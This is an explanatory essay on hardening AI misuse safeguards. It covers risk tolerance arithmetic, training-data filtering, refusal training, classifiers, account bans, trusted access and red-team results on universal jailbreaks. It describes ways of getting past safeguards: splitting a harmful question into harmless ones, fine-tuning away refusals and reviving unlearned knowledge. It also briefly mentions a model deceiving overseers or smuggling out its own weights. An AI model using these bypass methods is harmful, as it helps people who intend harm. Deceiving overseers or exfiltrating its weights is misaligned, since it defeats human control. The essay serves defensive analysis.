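# Hardening AI safeguards and deciding how much risk is too much

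## What do inherent risk, safeguards and risk tolerance mean?

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops people from using an AI model's dangerous abilities, or that limits the harm if they do. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and check who their users are. Hardening a safeguard means making it work despite foreseeable errors and people's attempts to defeat it. No safeguard works perfectly, so some risk remains, and somebody has to decide how much is too much. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices faced that decision long before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

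In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

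A company with such a model on its servers can release it, restrict it or withhold it. Anthropic gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted, and released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards. Not everyone considered the judgement about new weapons settled. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and carry out independent risk assessments. To tell whether Anthropic chose well, one would need to know how dangerous the model is without vetting or safeguards (its inherent risk), how much of that danger the vetting and safeguards remove, and how much danger people are prepared to accept (their risk tolerance).

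### Hazard, risk and tolerance

A hazard is a potential source of harm. This definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known to engineers as Guide 51, which is international guidance for people who draft safety standards. High voltage, a pathogen in a freezer, and an AI model's ability to help someone make that pathogen are all hazards.

A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, so the guide defines risk separately, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a model that can help with weapons, exposure is roughly the number of people with bad intentions who can get access to that ability. The hazardous event is one of them succeeding with the model's help, and the chance of limiting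 the harm depends on police, doctors and vaccines. Two companies with identical models could run very different risks if one sells access to everybody and the other only to forty laboratories. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and are less systematic about how people will access and use it.

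ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. Its companion vocabulary, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), therefore counts insurance as a way of treating risk. On that definition, a company could treat the risk of a mass poisoning by insuring itself against lawsuits, which would do nothing for the people poisoned. Ziosi and colleagues borrow the structure of ISO 31000 but prefer the content of Guide 51, because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) can threaten lives. They do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, which seems right for anything that could start an epidemic.

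Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies a safeguard, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Neither Guide 51 nor the ISO vocabulary defines the term "inherent risk", though Ziosi and colleagues report that most mature safety-critical industries rely on both concepts. Anthropic made a judgement about inherent risk in June 2026, when it wrote that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Uplift means how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it. Anthropic's judgement is in words, but estimating how much risk remains after safeguards eventually requires numbers. Residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes.

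Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as a world that already contains a rival's similar model. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if would-be attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how far developers should rely on this comparison.

The two standards differ on tolerance. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by what people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The ISO 31000 vocabulary defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or stakeholder to bear residual risk in order to achieve its objectives, which lets a company decide by its own standard. A firm that stands to earn billions from a model, and would suffer only a small part of the damage from an epidemic, may be ready to bear much more risk than the public is.

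In safety engineering, the risk owner is whoever has to decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that their systems are safe, treats this role as already implicit in the safety documents that AI companies publish.

A tolerance written down as a rule is called a risk acceptance criterion. Outsiders can check such a rule only if it states a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 10% on this point because the company promises an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level of risk but never gives the maximum it would accept. Setting a limit also gives the word "safe" a definite meaning, since a product is safe when its risk is within the tolerable level. A safe product may still hurt someone, so ISO/IEC recommend the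 term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

Harm can arrive by several routes, and a safeguard that closes one may leave another open. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from AI, sort the routes largely by asking who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, the user does: a hacker gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, as when it gives its overseers a confident answer that it knows to be wrong. In a mistake, nobody means any harm. A system running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. (They also describe structural risks, which grow out of the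 dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault.)

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" in a technical sense. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if the model could not put the cause into words, and as a mistake if the cause lies in the surroundings. Their example of a mistake is an AI system telling a joke about death, which would be funny on most days, to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. They do not offer the scheme as a strict classification. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), which would be both misuse and misalignment.

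"Misuse" also means different things in the two literatures. In Guide 51, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children. An employee who innocently connects a model to the wrong database commits misuse in that sense. Writers on AI mostly use the word for deliberate harm, so the employee's error would count as a mistake instead. This makes mistakes a wider category than the one Shah and colleagues describe, which covers gaps in the AI system's knowledge but not errors by its users.

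The distinction matters because attackers search for gaps in a safeguard, whereas accidents hit them only by chance. A safeguard that stops 95% of accidents in realistic tests will probably stop about 95% of them next year, provided people keep using the system in much the same way. A 95% rate measured against attackers holds only until someone finds a better attack. Shah and colleagues therefore expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to reduce mistakes drastically, and they judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Their judgement depends on developers taking those precautions. They consider it less secure for military uses, where competition may lead to deployment despite the risks, and for scientific research, where a system might develop a harmful technology without identifying it as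 harmful.

### How effective must a safeguard be?

The definitions above are enough to work out how good a safeguard has to be. Let R stand for the inherent risk, meaning the yearly probability of a disaster of some fixed severity. Let e stand for the effectiveness of the safeguards, meaning the share of that risk they remove. The residual risk is then R × (1 − e). If society tolerates at most T, the safeguards must bring R × (1 − e) down to T or lower, and rearranging gives:

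required effectiveness = 1 − (tolerated risk / inherent risk)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Safeguards that stop 95% of the risk reduce that to 1 in 20,000. If society tolerates only 1 in 100,000, the remaining risk is still five times too high, and the safeguards need to stop 99%. If the next model is ten times as dangerous and the tolerance stays the same, its safeguards need to stop 99.9%.

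| Hypothetical inherent risk per year | Residual risk with 95% effective safeguards | Effectiveness needed to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.9% |

If inherent risk rises tenfold and the risk tolerance stays the same, the share of risk that gets past the safeguards must fall tenfold. Safeguards that stopped 99% would then have to stop 99.9%, so that 1 part in 1,000 gets through instead of 1 in 100.

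Effectiveness (e) in this formula is a share of risk, and the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks is by itself a poor guide to it. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, each independently of the last, an attacker who needs one answer and tries fifty times has about a 92% chance of succeeding, because the chance that all fifty attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the developer instead closes the account at the first blocked request, and the attacker needs ten answers in a row, the same filter will almost always stop him unless he opens more accounts.

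The inherent risk is also uncertain. If the true figure is ten times the estimate, a developer who built safeguards to the 99% standard needed 99.9%. The usual remedy is a safety margin, a gap between the estimated risk and the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for weak tests, later gains in a model's abilities and people getting around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out this margin.

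### Remove the hazard, guard it, warn the user

A developer can reduce residual risk by lowering R or by raising e, and safety engineers have a settled preference for lowering R. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. If a machine can crush a hand, the designer should first try to do without the crushing part, then put a cage around it if it has to stay, and only then print a warning. ISO/IEC's reason is that protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be defeated, and users might not follow instructions. A warning must never replace a guard or a better design.

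Removing the hazard itself from an AI model would mean that the model cannot help with a weapon because it never learned how. Developers can attempt this by filtering the training data. Ziosi and colleagues call such filtering deceptively difficult because it is costly, lets errors through and can degrade the data. They also cite emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge of complex scientific subjects. This is encouraging for preventing help with weapons, though the same does not seem to hold for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing a capability after training has been harder still. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had "remained elusive technically" and might remove too much useful ability, since much of the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine developer.

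Refusal training, filters and user vetting are guards, which restrict the use of an ability that the model still has. Usage policies and documentation are warnings, which may prevent mistakes but will not stop anyone who intends harm.

Some measures are hard to classify as either removing a hazard or guarding against it. Unlearning, for example, alters a trained model to suppress particular knowledge, but Ziosi and colleagues report that attackers can easily bring the knowledge back with clever prompting or a little further training. If an attacker can restore a capability, unlearning was a safeguard and did not remove the hazard. So for now, AI developers depend heavily on safeguards, which the standard ranks second.

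### When inherent risk exceeds tolerance

When people say that a model's inherent risk (R) exceeds what society tolerates (T), they may mean only that R is larger than T and the model therefore needs safeguards, as a power station ordinarily does. They may also mean that R is so large that no available safeguard could reduce the risk to T, so adding safeguards would not be enough.

If the best safeguards anyone can demonstrate remove a share m of the risk, the highest inherent risk they can handle is T / (1 − m), where T is the risk tolerance. With a hypothetical m of 99% and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, that ceiling is 1 in 1,000. A model with an inherent risk of 1 in 2,000 has 50 times the tolerated risk, but its developer can still release it with those safeguards. At 1 in 500, the model is over the ceiling, and the safeguards can't reduce its risk enough. Even if the model stays the same,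 better filters raise the ceiling, and a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse) can suddenly lower it.

All this assumes that the risk tolerance stays fixed, which Guide 51 does not quite guarantee. ISO/IEC list several ways to determine tolerable risk, including the values of society, cost effectiveness, and a balance between absolute safety and "what is achievable". If the limit depends on what is achievable, a developer whose safeguards fall short can argue that the limit was too strict, and no model will ever be too dangerous to release. A limit can rule out a model only if whoever set it did so without first considering what the safeguards could achieve.

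If a fixed limit rules a model out, the remaining option is what the ISO vocabulary calls risk avoidance, an informed decision to stay out of an activity or withdraw from it. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues say that AI developers facing an unacceptable risk must add mitigations until it becomes acceptable, halt deployment, or recall a model that is already on the market. A recall works only if the developer still controls every copy of the model.

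## What would make a dangerous AI capability inaccessible?

Nobody can put a dangerous ability completely out of reach while a model has it and people can use the model. In practice, the ability is inaccessible to an attacker if reaching it would take more time, skill, money or risk of getting caught than the attacker will accept. That limit varies between attackers. A safeguard that takes a month to get around will stop most people with a grudge, but a state weapons programme can assign a team to it.

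Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Their hypothetical developer gives a list of harmful requests to a red team (people playing the attacker) and plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers. If each one takes six hours to extract, he needs 240 hours, or six working weeks. If he instead spends 60 hours finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) and then gets each answer in ten minutes, he needs just under 67 hours.

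A developer can make only its own model harder to misuse, and someone whom that model refuses may look for another with weaker safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies.

Developers have the most control when they keep the model on their own servers and users send it requests over the internet. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey by Isabella Duan and others, sorts current safeguards into five kinds. Two change the model itself, by filtering its training data and by training it further afterwards. Two more, monitoring and access control, operate while people use the model. The fifth is testing before release, which helps the developer design the other safeguards and set the conditions for release. Much of the detail below comes from a technical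 report on safeguards and a brief on biological misuse, both published in 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum is describing its own members' practices, so its admissions of their failures are probably the most reliable part.

### Filtering the training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text, and the developer can remove dangerous material from that collection before training starts. The simplest filters drop every document that contains certain terms. Others use classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories, to find documents about weapons development or detailed methods of attack.

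Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. Newer filters work on single tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a digest of recent research, reports that these filters work better than filtering whole documents.

Even perfect filtering of the training data would leave gaps. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis that nobody had written down. An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a scientific paper into the conversation, and a model with a good grasp of ordinary biology may be able to explain it. Filtering therefore probably works best against novices who don't know which paper they need. If the developer discovers after training that the filter missed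 something or removed too much, the thorough remedy is to retrain the model, which is expensive. The advantage of filtering is that users can't simply switch it off, which matters especially for models that anyone can download.

The Forum's brief on biological misuse also lists a stranger proposal, "false learning", in which the developer trains the model on plausible but wrong instructions for making a pathogen. An attacker would waste time on them, but a legitimate researcher might too, and nobody knows how else the false biology would affect the model's reliability.

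### Training the model to refuse

After its first round of training, a model has broad abilities and no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. They also ask people to choose the better of two answers, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. In a cheaper variant, an AI system compares the answers, guided by written principles.

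Refusal takes little extra computing because the model does it without a separate system checking the conversation. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, so attackers rephrase the request, put it in a story, or claim to be vaccine researchers, which the model can't verify. Where a developer lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusals, so the developer also has to screen the customers' examples.

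An attacker can also break a harmful question into harmless ones. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who wants to know how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection. A model would refuse to answer that, but it would probably answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which a student might ask before an exam. By asking enough such questions, an attacker might assemble the answer to the first one. This requires no jailbreak, because the developer wanted the model to give each of those answers.

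Developers can collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them, which helps more against those attacks than against new ones. If they overdo this training, the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

### Screening requests and answers

Classifiers separate from the main model can also check a conversation as it happens. They examine what the user types and what the model produces, and block whatever looks dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes three main kinds, which differ mostly in cost.

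A developer can ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful. This is quick to set up, but it means running a second model on every exchange. A classifier trained for the task takes longer to set up but costs less to run per request, and it can stop an answer halfway through. The cheapest kind to run is the linear probe. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a simple formula that uses them to estimate whether the model is producing something harmful. The probe adds almost no delay, but the developer usually has to retrain it for each new model, and it may do badly on examples unlike those it was trained on.

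Anthropic's work shows how quickly the costs have fallen. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers wrote down rules about what content was allowed and forbidden, used them to generate training examples, and trained classifiers on the result. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which comes to about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor in two stages, where a probe checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This takes roughly a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of real queries. (The two refusal rates aren't strictly comparable, since one counts conversations and the other counts queries.)

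Classifiers share some of the weaknesses of refusal training. An attacker can get a harmful request past them by splitting it into harmless-looking fragments, particularly if the fragments are spread over several accounts. A classifier that uses little compute has a further weakness. If the main model is much more capable, an attacker may find a way to phrase a question that only the main model can interpret.

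People can review what the classifiers flag, as authorised Microsoft employees do for the company's Azure OpenAI Service. At least for now, people are better than classifiers at judging ambiguous cases and are harder to fool. But they are slow, and users may not like strangers reading their conversations.

### What the text cannot show

Filters, refusals and classifiers all work by assessing text. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that text is often the wrong thing to assess, because the harm depends on circumstances the model has no information about.

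Their best example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to look at a file. Thousands of honest emails do the same every day. The malicious part is the file, which the model never receives, so making the model refuse to write phishing emails would mean making it refuse to write ordinary emails too.

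Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to biology too. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns growing cells and handling materials, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. Propagandists can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Otherwise, they want the main defences to be where attacks arrive. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which have been improving for decades.

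Part of the 2024 argument about biology is now dated. It held that information about making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons suggests that models now offer more than a search engine does. Defences outside the model are also less complete in biology than in email. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that the law did not require this and that some companies did not do it. The central point still holds, because a question about surface proteins looks as innocent now as it did in 2024.

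One response, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but objects to the sweeping conclusion. It argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which belongs where takes care. That seems correct, but it doesn't explain where the missing context would come from. A more useful reply is that the developer can get that context by watching what an account does over time and finding out who the user is.

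### Watching accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that monitoring queries and identifying malicious use afterwards is "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into a model. Investigators can learn far more from the hundreds of requests an account may have sent than from any one of them. For example, four thousand persuasive emails, each addressed to a different stranger and mentioning the same attachment, would suggest malicious use in a way that a single email would not. If an attack has taken place, such as a disinformation campaign that used a model's output, investigators can also treat it as evidence of what the user intended.

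Developers keep logs, look for suspicious patterns, and suspend or ban accounts. In severe cases they can inform the police. The Frontier Model Forum also lists throttling, or "tar pitting", as an experimental technique, in which the system slows or degrades its answers to a persistent attacker without telling him. An attacker who is refused knows to try a different wording, but he might waste a week on a subtly degraded answer. A legitimate scientist flagged by mistake could lose time in the same way.

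Patterns of use are hard to interpret because a virologist's ordinary work can look a lot like an attacker's. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts so that none of them shows a pattern. Monitoring that detects misuse only afterwards may come too late, because banning a user doesn't remove answers they have already copied. Such monitoring is more useful against a project that needs months of help than against one that needs a single paragraph.

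Outsiders can't easily judge how well these measures work in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to tell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited, and said that developers vary widely in how much they share about their monitoring.

### Checking who is asking

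The other way to get context is trusted access, in which a developer gives a dangerous capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In Wybitul's proposal, experts would first divide a subject such as pathogen biology into categories by risk and decide what proof each category requires. When the model starts to produce an answer, a classifier would identify the answer's category, and the system would check whether the user has the right credentials. If not, the system could refuse and tell the user what proof to provide or, in a borderline case, answer and keep a closer record.

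In Wybitul's illustration, anyone can get basic biological knowledge. Protocols for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, require an identity check, which existing commercial services offer for under $2 per user. Details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Without one, a student preparing for an exam would have to find a textbook, and an attacker who had split his question into harmless pieces would be unable to get the pieces either. Wybitul presents this as a high-level proposal, and nobody had yet tested whether classifiers could reliably sort answers into such categories.

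OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, runs a trusted-access programme for computer security. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it as a pilot in February, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April the company added further tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more capable in security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that the new model refuses fewer requests. For instance, it can help users work out what a program does without its source code, a technique used by defenders to study malware and by attackers to look for weaknesses.

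Vetting gives users access to more capabilities, but not all of them. OpenAI says that approved defenders using the later GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or check that a repair works. Its safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. From June 2026, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account protection, which is sensible because approved accounts are worth stealing.

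It also points to the main weakness of trusted access, which is that every approved user is a possible source of misuse. Suppose that each year 1 approved user in 1,000 is malicious or loses control of the account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 4% with 40 users and over 99% with 5,000. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", and these figures show why the safeguards need to continue after a user is approved. The Forum suggests continued monitoring of people with special access, except for those who work with classified information, who may also need privacy from the developer.

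Checking users largely answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in biology, because few people need the dangerous material and many of those who do already hold some certificate. It hardly helps with phishing, because almost everybody needs to write emails, nobody issues licences for it, and knowing a user's name does not reveal what they will attach. Identity is also only a rough guide to purpose, since a qualified scientist can have bad intentions. Their argument is therefore stronger for abilities that ordinary people use every day than for the specialised ones that worry governments most.

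### How much two layers add

Since every safeguard fails against some attacks, developers use several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, calls this defence in depth and says it is meant to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. A second safeguard adds less protection if it fails against the same attacks as the first.

Take two layers that each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

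share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first let through, and 1% of attacks succeed. If one weakness defeats both layers, the second misses everything the first missed, and 10% succeed. If their failures partly overlap, so that the second layer misses half of what reaches it, 5% succeed. Five independent layers with the same 10% miss rate would let through only 1 attack in 100,000. A developer who multiplies miss rates together without checking for shared weaknesses will get similarly low figures, even if the layers do share weaknesses and far more attacks would succeed.

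Layers of safeguards probably share some weaknesses. Attackers who get past the first layer tend to be more skilled than average, because that layer has stopped the clumsy ones. Refusal training and classifiers both rely on assessing text, so splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces may defeat both. An identity check fails for other reasons, such as a stolen passport, and skill at wording questions does not help anyone steal a passport. Adding a different kind of check will therefore usually improve protection more than adding another classifier, even if the classifier scores better when tested alone.

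This is also why developers need to test layers both separately and together. The Frontier Model Forum says that separate tests show where each layer is weak, while combined tests show how the whole system behaves and can reveal problems that appear only in combination. Only combined tests measure how much the layers' failures overlap.

### A hundred tries

Attackers can also try again, as in the earlier example of a filter facing fifty attempts. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who spends an afternoon trying 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

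Bans change this by limiting how many tries each account gets. The table shows the results if each try still has a 1% chance of success and the system detects every failure.

| When the developer closes the account | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 blocked request | 1% | 69 |
| After 5 blocked requests | 4.9% | 14 |
| After 20 blocked requests | 18.2% | 4 |
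| Never | Approaches 100% | 1 |

Bans and identity checks are much more effective together than either is alone. Opening 69 accounts is only a nuisance if each needs just an email address, but if each needs a separate identity document, it takes a criminal operation whose suppliers might expose it. However, closing accounts after a single blocked request would also shut out every scientist whom the classifier misjudged once.

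In practice, an attacker's attempts are not independent. Repeating a failed request may have almost no chance of working, but the chance rises if the attacker learns from each refusal. It rises most after the first success, because wording that worked once will often work again, so a 1% chance can become near certainty for every later request.

The faster a developer patches a jailbreak, the less an attacker can do with it. Suppose an attacker takes two weeks to find a jailbreak and needs another month of answers to finish his project. If the developer notices and patches it within two days, he has to find another with most of his questions unanswered. If the developer takes two months, he has in effect had the model without safeguards. If he posts the jailbreak online, others can use it without the two weeks of searching. Through *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum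 tell one another about jailbreaks and other attacks, so a discovery at one company can lead to a repair at another. But developers can't patch or share warnings about a jailbreak that none of them has noticed, and careful attackers don't post theirs.

### What over-blocking costs

Every layer also stops people who mean no harm. A refusal rate of 0.05% is 1 query in 2,000, which most users will never notice. But suppose a service handles 10 million queries a day and ten of them come from real attackers. At that rate, even if the system catches all ten, it will also refuse 4,990 innocent queries, or about 500 for each attack. Attackers are so rare that a somewhat better classifier would still refuse far more innocent queries than attacks.

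The average also doesn't show who gets refused. If biologists send 1 query in 200 and all the refusals fall on them, the same 0.05% overall rate means the model refuses one in ten of their queries. Someone developing a vaccine might reasonably give up on it. Security work has the same problem, because a defender often has to show that an attack works to show that the repair stops it. A safeguard makes things worse if it refuses the defender while the attacker uses a less careful company's model.

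Trusted access can relieve some of this. Wybitul points out that if a developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, no legitimate user is worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal as before. He adds that safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, which is doubtful for a check that costs $2. Asking for proof on questions that previously required none does burden honest users. To estimate the worst case, Wybitul imagines a crude system that demands proof for every question about pathogens, and he calculates that this would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure supports his argument for biology, but the share would be much higher for programming, where a crude rule would catch a large part of what people use these models for.

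Requiring proof of identity reduces users' privacy, which refusal rates don't measure. It links a real name to a record of questions, and that record can leak, or a government can demand it. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that let a company study how people use a model without exposing individual conversations. Such tools may conflict with the close monitoring of accounts that makes bans effective, and developers will have to decide how to balance privacy against monitoring.

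Checks also favour people whose credentials are easy to verify. A biologist at a famous university has an institutional address and a certificate that an American company will recognise. An equally competent biologist may live in a country that issues no such certificate, or one that the company blocks because of sanctions. Blocking by country is also easy to evade with software that disguises the user's location, so it may stop honest biologists more reliably than spies. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve such people by hand in the meantime. Employees of an AI company would then be deciding which scientists may ask about viruses.

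## How well do hardened safeguards hold against determined attackers?

The strongest safeguards now take a skilled attacker far more work to break than earlier ones did, and published tests in 2026 found no universal jailbreak for a few of the best-protected models. Breaking the safeguards on other companies' models that year cost less than $300. Even the best results come from tests that involved much less effort than a government could mount.

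Most evidence on how well safeguards hold comes from testers whom developers or governments ask to break them. These testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on every question. Making a weapon requires answers to many questions, and someone with a universal jailbreak effectively has a model without safeguards.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype of its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users type and what the model answers. The task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 people participated actively over two months, and *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that they spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total.

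An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the testers' 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a programming error outside the classifier that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged the answer.

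The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A filter that refuses that much will stop many attacks even if it isn't good at recognising them. Anthropic then built the more practical version with the 0.38-point rise in refusals, but the paper reports only automated attacks on it. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. That is a large improvement, but the attempts were a fixed list, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers hold against a person who learns from failed attempts.

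In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break its safeguards. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions that the safeguards were meant to block. The safeguards held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have affected the timing. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

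The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Software showed the participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated the most persistent users and fixed the weaknesses they found.

Anthropic then built several more versions and had bounty hunters attack each one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it got answers to all eight.

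| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as later retested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

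The final version had the lowest rate of serious failures, but the counts are so small that luck could explain much of the difference. If failures occur at random, 198,000 attempts at the first generation's rate would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the second-to-last version's rate, one or none would occur nearly half the time. The testers also didn't always face the same questions or bounty terms.

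The cost saving is much clearer. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with nearly 25% for the first generation. At that price, computing cost is a poor reason for a developer not to use such classifiers.

An attack that gets past the safeguards may also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested this on difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the first generation of safeguards. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. These errors would hinder novices most, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, so Anthropic expects that attackers could find others that lower it even less.

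### The UK institute's results

Developers choose how to test their own products and which results to publish, so tests by outsiders deserve more weight. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers two years of testing on models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

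An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards and obtain answers about biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another system released six months later. Much of the difference arose because the expert could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to invent a new attack against the later one. The institute thinks a novice would take far longer.

The increase is about fortyfold, which is progress, but seven hours is only one working day, and the comparison covers just two systems. The institute also found that some very recent systems were vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks.

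Anthropic's bounty hunters took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for its first-generation safeguards. The institute's experts attacked a different system under different rules, so the figures don't show that they were four times as fast. Still, people who break models professionally should need fewer hours than bounty hunters, so a thousand hours of testing could be far more demanding with some testers than with others.

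### Differences between companies and subjects

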